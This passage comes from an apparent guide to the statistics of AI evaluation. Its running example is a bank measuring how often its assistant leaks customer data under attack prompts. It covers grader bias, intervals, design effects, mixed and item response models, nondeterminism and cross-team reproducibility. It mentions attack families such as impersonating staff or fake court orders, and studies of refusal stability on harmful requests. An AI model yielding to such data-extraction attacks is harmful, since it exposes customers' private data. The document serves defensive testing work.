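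Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models seem to favour their own kind of answer even when its source is hidden. Adding or removing a rubric also didn't change the bias in a way that an evaluator could use to control it.

The effect varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favour their own answers, that two weaker Claude models show almost no bias, and that Llama 3 8B is biased against its own. Choosing a grader from a third developer is sensible, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models also favour others that behave similarly, so this precaution does not fully solve the problem.

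These studies concern preferences between answers, so the bias may be larger or smaller when the grader checks whether a response contains a real customer's address. The bank can measure the difference by having people label a sample of responses from each assistant and comparing the grader's error rates on the two samples.

A panel of graders from different developers should reduce this kind of bias, but human labels are still necessary. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four graders were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

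### When competent people disagree

Unlike the responses discussed so far, some have no single correct label. For example, if the assistant confirms that a named person is a customer, a careful reviewer may think that both "leak" and "no leak" are reasonable under the rubric. If the form offers only those two options, the reviewer has to pick one, and the choice may depend on little more than habit.

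In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how forcing raters to choose a single label affects validation. Suppose a reviewer and a grader both consider a response borderline, but the reviewer labels such cases "no leak" and the grader labels them "leak". This counts as a grader error, although they agree about the response. A grader can also match the reviewer's forced choices for the wrong reasons. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices aren't enough to recover the full set of labels that raters considered reasonable, unless the instructions specify what to do with borderline cases.

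Guerdan and colleagues then examined eight language models as graders on 11 rating tasks, such as judging toxicity or factual consistency. They asked each model both for a single label and for every label that could reasonably apply. The usual method ranks models by their agreement with people's forced choices. In one analysis of toxicity ratings, its top-ranked model was 30% worse at reproducing people's decisions than the best model, which it ranked seventh out of eight. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to model which other labels people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. The rankings therefore show how wrong the usual method can be, but it is less certain how often it goes that wrong in practice.

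The paper's first recommendation, which takes almost no effort, is to tell raters how to resolve borderline cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every label they consider reasonable. Where forced choices already exist, it helps to collect both kinds of rating for a small subset. In the paper's experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. Whoever uses the score can then decide how to count the borderline cases. A bank deciding whether to launch would probably count them as leaks, because a missed leak does more harm than a delay.

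A vendor might ask why human labels should be the standard when people disagree this much. Parents disagreed in *CAREBench*, and Seah and colleagues report that their annotators sometimes saw the same agent's actions differently, and that some were readier than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. They could not settle in general whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

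The vendor is right about some questions. Whether a string of digits matches a record in the database is a matter of fact, and a lookup is a more reliable check than a tired reviewer. For those questions, the bank should use the database as the standard and correct the reviewers' mistakes. But a grader's consistency can't settle whether confirming that somebody is a customer counts as a leak, because the bank has to decide what it means by a leak and answer for that decision.

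The bank can also measure how much the disagreement affects the estimate. Suppose that 12 of the 14 responses its reviewers disputed were flagged and 2 were not, and that the final decision counted 7 of the 12 and 1 of the 2 as leaks. Each unflagged response represents four in the estimate. If none of the 14 were leaks, the estimate would fall from 78 to 67, or 3.35%. If all of them were, it would rise to 87, or 4.35%. The best estimate stays below 5% either way, so the disputed cases alone do not decide the result. If they did, the bank's data protection officer would need to settle the definition of a leak, preferably without knowing which answer would let the product launch.

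## Calculating the uncertainty of a score

The bank's score would probably change slightly if it ran the test again, and probably more if somebody wrote 400 new prompts first. An interval around the 6% can account for the first kind of change alone or for both, and the choice can alter the verdict. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state which kinds of change their interval covers.

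### These prompts, or all prompts like them

The report uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all potential questions similar to them. The same distinction applies to the bank's test, which counts leaks instead of correct answers. If the bank wants to know just how the assistant does on its 400 prompts, chance affects only the assistant's responses, which can vary from one try to the next. If it wants to know how the assistant does on all similar prompts, chance also affects which 400 of them are in the test.

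A single yes-or-no result with a 6% rate has a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Suppose that half of this comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between tries of the same prompt, which amounts to a within-prompt correlation of 0.5. The standard errors are then

- for these 400 prompts: √(0.0282/2,000) = 0.38 percentage points
- for all similar prompts: √(0.0282/400 + 0.0282/2,000) = 0.92 percentage points

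Multiplying each standard error by 1.96 gives 95% intervals of 6% ± 0.7 points and 6% ± 1.8 points. If every flag is correct, the first interval (5.3% to 6.7%) is above the bank's limit, while the second (4.2% to 7.8%) includes it. Many testers would instead treat the 2,000 responses as independent and get ± 1.0 points, which is too wide for the first question and too narrow for the second.

The fixed-prompt interval suits checking whether engineers have corrected 24 known weaknesses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the similar example of a driving test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. The bank's written claim covers any English message from an outsider, so it needs the wider interval.

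That interval assumes that the 400 prompts are a random sample of a wider population, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls hypothetical and unseen. Nobody at the bank drew the prompts at random from all possible attacks, so the ± 1.8 points describe other prompts the same staff might have written, with the same mix of attack families. If real fraudsters mostly pose as bank staff, or use a trick nobody at the bank has thought of, their success rate could be far outside the interval. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, places the question of whether results generalise from the test items to the property of interest logically before statistical questions such as the width of an interval.

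### Repeated and related prompts

Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much correlation inflates the variance of an average. With *m* responses per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of *ρ*, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For the bank, this is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The variance triples, so the interval widens by a factor of √3, from ± 1.0 to ± 1.8 points. The 2,000 responses carry about as much information as 667 independent ones.

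The bank can average the five labels for each prompt and calculate an ordinary standard error from the 400 averages, so it doesn't have to assume a correlation. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, does this with three runs of each of its 394 tasks. At the bank, a score of 6% would have an interval of ± 2.3 points if 24 prompts worked on all five tries and the rest never worked, but only ± 0.9 points if 120 prompts each worked once.

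Prompts can also resemble each other. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for groups of related items:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group, of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

*sᵢ* is the score on item *i* and *s̄* is the overall average. If scores on related items tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

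*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing many samples of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time when their calculation ignored the templates. Coding tasks from the same software repository were much less alike than variants of a template, with a typical correlation of about 0.04 compared with 0.74.

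Suppose the bank's 400 prompts consist of 40 ideas, each worded in ten ways, and the average results for two wordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation introduces a further design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which widens the interval from ± 1.8 points to ± 4.2. The test could then hardly distinguish a good assistant from a bad one.

The cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the score after redrawing whole sources at random, also fails when the prompts come from very few sources, because the results then contain too little information about how sources differ. In Qiu's experiments, its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single software repository, because redrawing one repository always returns the same data. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier or pilot results and widened the ordinary interval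 by the square root of the design effect. On concentrated sets of problems, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, however, coverage fell as low as 76%. The bank should therefore be cautious about an interval for the share of prompts that a persistent attacker could eventually make work.

### Adding the grader's errors

After people had checked some of the grader's labels, the bank's best estimate of the leak rate was 3.9% instead of 6%. The earlier range for this estimate allowed for the unread responses but not for the choice of prompts. A bootstrap over prompts can include both:

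1. Draw 400 prompts at random from the original 400, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all five responses to each drawn prompt, with the grader's labels and any human labels.
3. Recalculate the corrected leak rate as before.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping the human labels with their prompts preserves any tendency for the grader to make the same mistake on every response to a prompt. If the prompts are rewordings of 40 ideas, the bank should draw ideas, each with all its prompts, instead of individual prompts.

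With a leak rate of 3.9% and the same design effect of 3, the choice of prompts and the variation between tries contribute a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, and the unread responses contribute about 0.4. The combined standard error is √(0.75² + 0.4²) = 0.85 points, so the interval is roughly 3.9% ± 1.7 points, or 2.2% to 5.6%, which still includes the 5% limit.

The bootstrap result would be approximate because the reviewers found only four missed leaks. If those came from four different prompts, about 2% of the redrawn samples would contain none of them. Reading more unflagged responses would improve the interval more than drawing more bootstrap samples.

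Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, helps with deciding how many labels are worth collecting. If people label *N*ₗ of *N* responses chosen at random, prediction-powered inference makes those labels worth about

*N*ₗ / (1 − *r*²(1 − *N*ₗ/*N*))

labels used alone, where *r* is the correlation between the grader and the people. From the bank's earlier table, *r*² is about 0.39. Labelling 400 of the 2,000 responses would therefore be about as informative as labelling 580 without the grader, before any allowance for related responses. Arawjo recommends an *r*² of at least 0.4 and a minimum of 30 human labels per system, and advises against using a grader whose *r*² is below 0.2.

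### When nothing fails

If a later version of the assistant produces no leaks, the detection limit described in the comparison with chemistry applies. For 400 independent prompts and a perfect grader, that limit is about 0.75% at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates it by dividing 3 by the number of independent attempts.

The number of clean results the bank needs depends on the leak rate it wants to rule out. Fifty-nine independent clean prompts are enough to show that the rate is below 5%, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the grader catches only 79% of leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate from 400 clean prompts rises from 0.75% to about 0.95%.

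The 2,000 clean responses provide no information about the correlation between repeated tries, so the bank would have to use a value from an earlier version. With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 responses count as about 667, which gives an upper bound of roughly 0.45%. Related wordings can raise the bound further. If all ten wordings of each idea always succeeded or failed together, 400 clean prompts would count as only 40, and the rate could still be as high as 7.2%. In that extreme case, even a perfect result would not show that the assistant met the bank's limit.

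### How many prompts and repeats to use

For a single system, the variance of the score is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*)

where *p* is the rate, *n* the number of unrelated prompts and *K* the number of tries per prompt. Increasing *K* shrinks only the second part. With a 6% rate and a correlation of 0.5, the bank could expect these intervals:

| Prompts | Tries per prompt | Responses | 95% interval |
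|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ± 2.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | ± 1.8 points |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | ± 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | ± 1.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ± 1.0 points |

For the same number of responses, new prompts are much more useful than repeats of old ones. They also take more work to write, and the benefit disappears if staff just reword existing prompts. The bank should keep at least two tries per prompt, because with only one it can't separate differences between prompts from random variation between tries.

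The bank can also calculate how large a test it needs to make the launch decision. Suppose the true leak rate is 3.9% and reviewers read every response. The bank would need about 1,460 unrelated prompts, with five tries each, for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 5%. With about 710 prompts, the chance is 50%. If 1,460 prompts are too many, the managers could base the decision on the best estimate or ask the engineers to lower the leak rate.

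Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random variation. In his example of true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions. It can also shift the average. At the bank, lowering the temperature would mean testing an assistant that behaves differently from the one customers will use.

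### The dispute over small tests

Intervals of the form "estimate ± 1.96 standard errors" rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends these intervals for evaluations with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that many specialised tests are too small for this method.

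They simulated 80,000 sets of results, with between 3 and 100 questions each, for models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also performed poorly. The Wilson interval, which the bank used for its planted leaks, and a simple Bayesian interval both did well. With small numbers of related questions, Miller's clustered standard errors were unreliable too, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping produced intervals with the right coverage.

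The normal approximation works poorly for safety tests because failure rates are often close to zero. If no responses fail, the formula gives 0% ± 0, which implies certainty. If the true leak rate is 1%, a test of 100 independent prompts has a 37% chance of finding no leaks, so the interval would miss the true rate at least that often. If the bank had only 20 prompts in one attack family and none worked, the normal approximation would put the rate at exactly zero, while the Wilson interval would extend to 16%.

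The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works well with thousands of questions, and the bank's 400 prompts fall between that and the small tests they warn about. A Wilson interval based on 667 effective responses runs from 4.4% to 8.1%, compared with 4.2% to 7.8% from the normal approximation, and the decision is the same with either. Bowyer and colleagues' alternatives are still the better default because they are almost as easy to calculate and perform no worse in large tests. The bank should certainly use them for individual attack families.

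### Mixed models, step by step

The methods so far work with averages. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) instead describes the chance of each individual result. Other fields have used such models for a long time, but AI evaluators rarely do. If the bank tests several assistants on the same prompts, its model might be

*Y* ~ Bernoulli(*p*)

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*ₛ + *γ*_f + *b*ᵢ

*b*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, *σ*²)

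*Y* is 1 if a response is a leak and 0 if it isn't. The first line treats *Y* as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "leak" with probability *p*. The second line converts *p* to log-odds, which can take any value, so the model can add up influences without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The terms on the right are as follows.

| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| *α* | The log-odds of a leak for a typical prompt, with a reference assistant and a reference attack family |
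| *β*ₛ | How much assistant *s* differs from the reference assistant |
| *γ*_f | How much attack family *f* differs from the reference family |
| *b*ᵢ | How much more or less effective prompt *i* is than others in its family |
| *σ* | How widely prompts in a family vary |

The assistants and families are fixed effects because the bank wants an estimate for each one. The prompts are random effects because the bank treats them as a sample from a larger population. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a statistical model of the same form to compare language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. The language models and questions are fixed effects, and the papers are random effects.

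The software has to average the probabilities over the whole range of prompts to get a leak rate for the wider population. Converting *α* alone would give the rate for a typical prompt, which can be very different. With one assistant, no family terms, *α* = −6.54 and *σ* = 3.8, a typical prompt causes a leak in about 0.14% of tries, but the average over all prompts is 6% because a few prompts work most of the time. These values also match the bank's within-prompt correlation of 0.5.

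The extra structure comes with assumptions, and the bank should check at least these:

- The prompt effects roughly follow a normal distribution. Staff can simulate 400 prompts from the fitted model and compare how many work zero, one, two, three, four or five times with the real counts. If 24 prompts always work and the others never do, the estimate of *σ* will grow without limit.
- Repeated tries of a prompt are independent once the model has allowed for that prompt's effectiveness. A shared conversation memory would break this assumption.
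- The same prompts are relatively effective against every assistant. If one assistant falls for stories about lost phones and another for fake court orders, the model needs an extra term for each combination of prompt and assistant.
- The prompts represent the population in the claim, which no statistical check can confirm.

The model also takes the labels as correct, so it needs either human labels or a separate allowance for the grader's mistakes.

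### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report* summarises the results and compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, uses repeated trials of each question without fitting a statistical model. The third fits a GLMM.

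All three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different intervals. The simplest method's intervals were much too wide for accuracy on the fixed questions, because they included uncertainty about which questions were in the test. For accuracy on the wider population, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three, followed by those of the regression-free method and then the GLMM. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, so a buyer could reach different conclusions from the same results depending on which accuracy they compared.

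The GLMM also estimated each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates, which may mean that different questions are hard for people and models or that the labels were wrong. The bank could use similar estimates to choose which responses to read first.

Finally, the GLMM separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On "Penguins in a Table", performance varied more between questions, but the models answered each one fairly consistently. On "Formal Fallacies", they were less consistent when they answered the same question again, so more repeats would reduce the uncertainty of a score more on this task than on "Penguins in a Table".

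NIST presents GLMMs as an addition to existing methods and says they quantify uncertainty more efficiently when evaluators specify them well. Arawjo points out that the analysis covers only binary results and that Keller and colleagues themselves consider very small benchmarks a problem for any frequentist method. The bank could reasonably use the bootstrap for its launch decision and a GLMM to learn which families and prompts cause the leaks.

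### Comparing systems

Suppose version 2.4 of the assistant leaks in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for version 2.3, and people have checked every label. If the bank had used different prompts for each version, the difference would be 2 points ± 2.3, so it might be due to chance. If it used the same 400 prompts, it can subtract the two results for each prompt before calculating the standard error:

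SE²(difference) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results across prompts. With a correlation of 0.7, the interval shrinks to ± 1.3 points and the improvement is clear. This costs nothing extra, as long as the bank keeps the result for each prompt and not just the two percentages.

Repeats are more useful in paired comparisons than in estimating a single rate. Pairing cancels much of the difference in difficulty between prompts, so random variation between tries makes up more of the remaining noise. Wang found that this variation was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions when comparing pairs of language models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a gap had to be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the questions and averaging several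 answers to each reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs:

*n* = (*z*_{α/2} + *z*_β)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K*_A + *σ*²_B/*K*_B) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, *ω*² is the variance between questions in the true difference between the systems, *σ*² is each system's average variance between answers to the same question, and *K* is the number of answers to each question. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the first bracket is about 2.8. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, increasing *K* from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

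In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes-or-no results from fewer than 100 items, the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the normal approximation, had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues and was faster to calculate. Arawjo also warns against testing raw grader labels for differences. In one simulation with a strongly biased grader, a test at the 5% level falsely found a difference about 37% of the time, even though the grader's kappa with people was 0.81. In a paired comparison, people should label both systems' responses to the same randomly chosen prompts.

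Comparing many systems increases the chance of finding a false difference. Eight assistants form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and the comparisons were independent, 28 tests at the 5% level would have a 76% chance of producing at least one false difference. The comparisons share data, so the actual chance would differ somewhat, but the bank still needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

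The choice of correction depends on the question. The Šidák correction widens all 28 intervals so that they are jointly reliable. Arawjo recommends it for intervals, and the Shaffer or Romano–Wolf procedures for significance tests. If the bank only wants to compare seven candidates with its current assistant, it can use Dunnett's test, as *Beyond State-of-the-Art* does with a baseline model. If the bank is exploring which of 40 attack families have become more effective, it might accept a few false findings and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits their expected share among the findings it reports. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this procedure to its main tests and labels the rest exploratory. The bank should likewise decide in advance which comparisons are its main tests and which are exploratory.

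### Score reliability and the limits of more items

When a bank chooses between assistants, it also needs to know how well the test separates them. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, expresses this as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to 350,000 judgements in which language models rated responses from 0 to 5. Leaving out two smaller terms, the formula is

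reliability = *σ*²ₛ / (*σ*²ₛ + *σ*²ₛᵢ/*n*ᵢ + *σ*²ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ)

where *σ*²ₛ is the variance between systems, *σ*²ₛᵢ comes from systems doing relatively well on different items, and *σ*²ₛⱼ comes from graders favouring different systems. More items (*n*ᵢ) reduce the second term in the denominator but leave the third unchanged. With a single grader, reliability therefore has a ceiling of *σ*²ₛ / (*σ*²ₛ + *σ*²ₛⱼ), however many items there are.

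On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, this ceiling was 0.60 when Anand analyzed all nine graders and 0.80 (before rounding, just below the conventional threshold of 0.8) with only the six current ones. Across four sets of items, the smallest detectable differences between systems ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, all larger than the median improvement of 0.28 points in 60 published comparisons. Asking the grader to choose between two responses instead of rating them separately nearly removed the ceiling, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

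These results concern ratings of quality, and a grader that checks for a customer's real address should depend less on taste. However, the service that ran Anand's graders stored earlier responses and returned an identical copy in 99.8% of repeated judgements, which made the graders look perfectly consistent. The same problem could affect the bank's tests, so the bank should confirm that its repeated judgements have different response identifiers.

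The choice between a narrow and a wide claim applies to graders too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used three language models to rate how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. Reliability was 0.93 if the three models were taken to represent all capable graders and 0.98 if the claim covered only those three. The 0.98 figure is legitimate, but only for ratings by those three models.

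### Item response models

Item response theory, which also comes from educational testing, estimates a system's ability and the properties of each item together. In its two-parameter form, the probability that system *m* passes item *j* is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ⱼ)))

where *θ*ₘ is the system's ability, *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty and *a*ⱼ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates weaker systems from stronger ones. If every item had the same discrimination, this would be a mixed model much like the bank's.

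*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to the responses of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate a language model's full score when each item was chosen based on the model's earlier responses. This reduced the cost of testing by at least 97%. A bank with many candidate assistants could use a short test like this to choose a few for full testing.

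It could not build one from its own results, because estimating the properties of items requires many different systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates than the large samples used in human testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to add statistical constraints to stabilise their estimates. The 25 items on AdvBench that looked most discriminating in one half of the models kept 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half without the constraints, and 68% with them.

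Ability also differs from a pass rate. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on items with different discrimination. The bank's 5% limit is a share of attempts, so the bank can compare an ability estimate with it only after converting the estimate back into a leak rate for a stated set of prompts.

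Item response models may be more useful to the bank for detecting changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate a system's ability from a 40-item test and raise an alarm if it differs from an earlier estimate by more than the test's imprecision could explain. A bank with access to a suitable published test could run it each week to check whether the supplier had replaced the underlying model without notice. This check could miss a replacement with similar ability, so the researchers also compare the system's responses with ones they collected earlier.

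## Repeating the test across runs, settings and laboratories

The interval around the bank's score covers the chance variation its own staff would see between runs. It leaves out the effect of anything that stayed the same in every run, such as the grader, the provider and the assistant's setup. To find out how much those things matter, somebody has to repeat the test. The same staff can check repeatability by running the test again with nothing changed, or robustness by making a change that shouldn't affect the result, such as reordering the prompts. Another team can check reproducibility by running the test themselves. Repeatability is the easiest of these to achieve, and on its own is weak evidence that a score is right.

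### Why identical runs differ

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A different draw early on can change the rest of the response. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so two runs should match exactly, but in practice they often differ.

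The cause is rounding. Many models run on BF16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. If the chip adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work and how many requests they process together. A supplier may process the bank's prompts alongside other customers' requests, so the order can depend on how busy the service is.

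Such errors are harmless when one token is far more probable than the rest, but they can change the order of two that are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 50% and "have" 44% on one set-up, but "have" led by 0.01 percentage points on another. The researchers ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points on the 30 questions of a mathematics contest. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, but the bank can choose those only if it runs the model itself.

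Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a test closer to the bank's. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a language model label every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The five labels differed for 5% to 12% of the requests at temperature zero, depending on the model, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The grader caused some of this variation, including at least 9 of the 81 requests with mixed labels for one model at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, switching graders lowered the share of requests with mixed labels over all 20 tries from 32% to 27.3%.

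The overall score can be much steadier than these figures, because new failures may offset new successes. The bank could get 6% in two runs with rather different lists of leaks. Engineers who correct only the prompts that leaked in one run will spend some of their time on noise and miss prompts that happened not to leak in that run.

AI agents take many steps in each task, so their runs can diverge at more points. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

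### Changes that should not matter

Companies that offer the same open model don't all run it the same way. Some use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and some allow only shorter inputs. The International Network warns that models offered under the same name can therefore have materially different capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, considers bugs and instability at providers the biggest source of evaluation errors.

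The computer that runs the test can also affect the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared agents given different amounts of computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least resources, while the leading models on such benchmarks often differ by only a few points. The bank's assistant looks up accounts rather than running code, but if a slow test server makes those lookups time out, the assistant has no account data to leak and appears safer than it is.

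A supplier can also replace a model without changing its name, or edit hidden instructions that it adds to the bank's own. The bank should request a dated version of the model if the supplier offers one.

A dependable assistant should treat "What's my balance?" and "How much is in my account?" alike, because they ask for the same thing. In a security test, however, an attack may work because of its exact wording. If a reworded attack fails, the bank has learnt something about that attack but hasn't necessarily found a fault in its measurement. Variation between wordings of an attack is therefore part of the uncertainty about the choice of prompts. The bank can fairly test robustness by rewording the grader's instructions without changing the definition of a leak.

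William Youden, the statistician who devised Youden's J, worked at NIST's predecessor and developed a way to check many small changes at once with few runs. The bank picks seven changes it believes are harmless, such as a new prompt order, another time of day, a different date format in the account records and reworded grader instructions. It then does eight runs, each with a different combination of changes. Each change is present in four of the runs, and each pair of changes occurs together in exactly two. The effect of a change is the average result of the four runs with it minus the average result of the four without it.

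If a single run has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points, as the bank calculated for its fixed set of prompts, each effect has a standard error of 0.38 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.27 points. One ordinary run and seven more with one change each would also take eight runs, but the standard error of each effect would be twice as large, at 0.54 points. But Youden's design assumes that the changes don't affect each other. If a new date format matters only in combination with the reworded grader instructions, the bank will attribute the effect to the wrong cause.

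### A trial with three teams

ISO 5725 is the international standard for estimating how accurate a measurement method is. In a typical trial, several laboratories each measure identical samples more than once, using the same written method. Suppose the bank and two outside firms each run the bank's test twice on version 2.3 of the assistant.

| Team | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
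| Bank | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Firm A | 8.9% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Firm B | 4.1% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

The calculation separates variation within teams from variation between them:

1. The variance of two results that differ by *d* is *d*²/2. Each team's results differ by 0.4, which gives 0.08 for every team. The square root, 0.28 percentage points, is the repeatability standard deviation.
2. The variance of the three averages is 5.92.
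3. Each average is based on two runs, so run-to-run variation accounts for 0.08/2 = 0.04 of that. The remaining 5.88 is the variance between teams.
4. A single result from a randomly chosen team varies for both reasons, so its variance is 5.88 + 0.08 = 5.96. The square root, 2.4 points, is the reproducibility standard deviation.

ISO 5725 multiplies each standard deviation by 2.8 to get a limit that the difference between two single results should exceed only about one time in 20. Two runs by the same team should rarely differ by more than 0.8 points, but runs by two different teams could differ by 6 points and still be within their limit of 6.8.

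Each team would think its score was stable. Under the 5% limit, Firm B would pass the assistant, but the bank and Firm A would fail it. More runs by the same team wouldn't help, because the average of 100 runs by one randomly chosen team would still have a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Three teams are too few to estimate the variation between teams well, and trials under ISO 5725 commonly involve eight to fifteen laboratories. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the team averages runs from about 1.3 to 15 points. But even the lower end of that interval is more than four times the repeatability figure, so the trial is large enough to show that the bank has a problem.

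To find the cause, the teams can exchange parts of the test. For example, Firm A could run its grader on the bank's saved responses. If it flags about 9% of them, most of the gap comes from the graders, and if it flags about 6%, the responses differ. This takes little work because nobody has to query the assistant again. The teams should also compare their rates after human reviewers correct them. The bank's own rate fell from 6% to 3.9% when people checked the labels, so faulty graders could account for much of the disagreement.

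If all three teams used the bank's 400 prompts, the 2.4 points reflect differences in set-up and grading. If each team wrote its own prompts from the bank's written claim, they also reflect differences in the choice of attacks. A figure that includes the choice of attacks would probably be larger and closer to what the bank needs to know.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have carried out similar comparisons through the International Network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these results for two of the benchmarks:

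| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), first results | 89.9% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading, with some unanswerable questions) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, the US and Singapore teams gave the model the same eight worked examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from each response and to the limit on response length. After the correction, the standard deviation between institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

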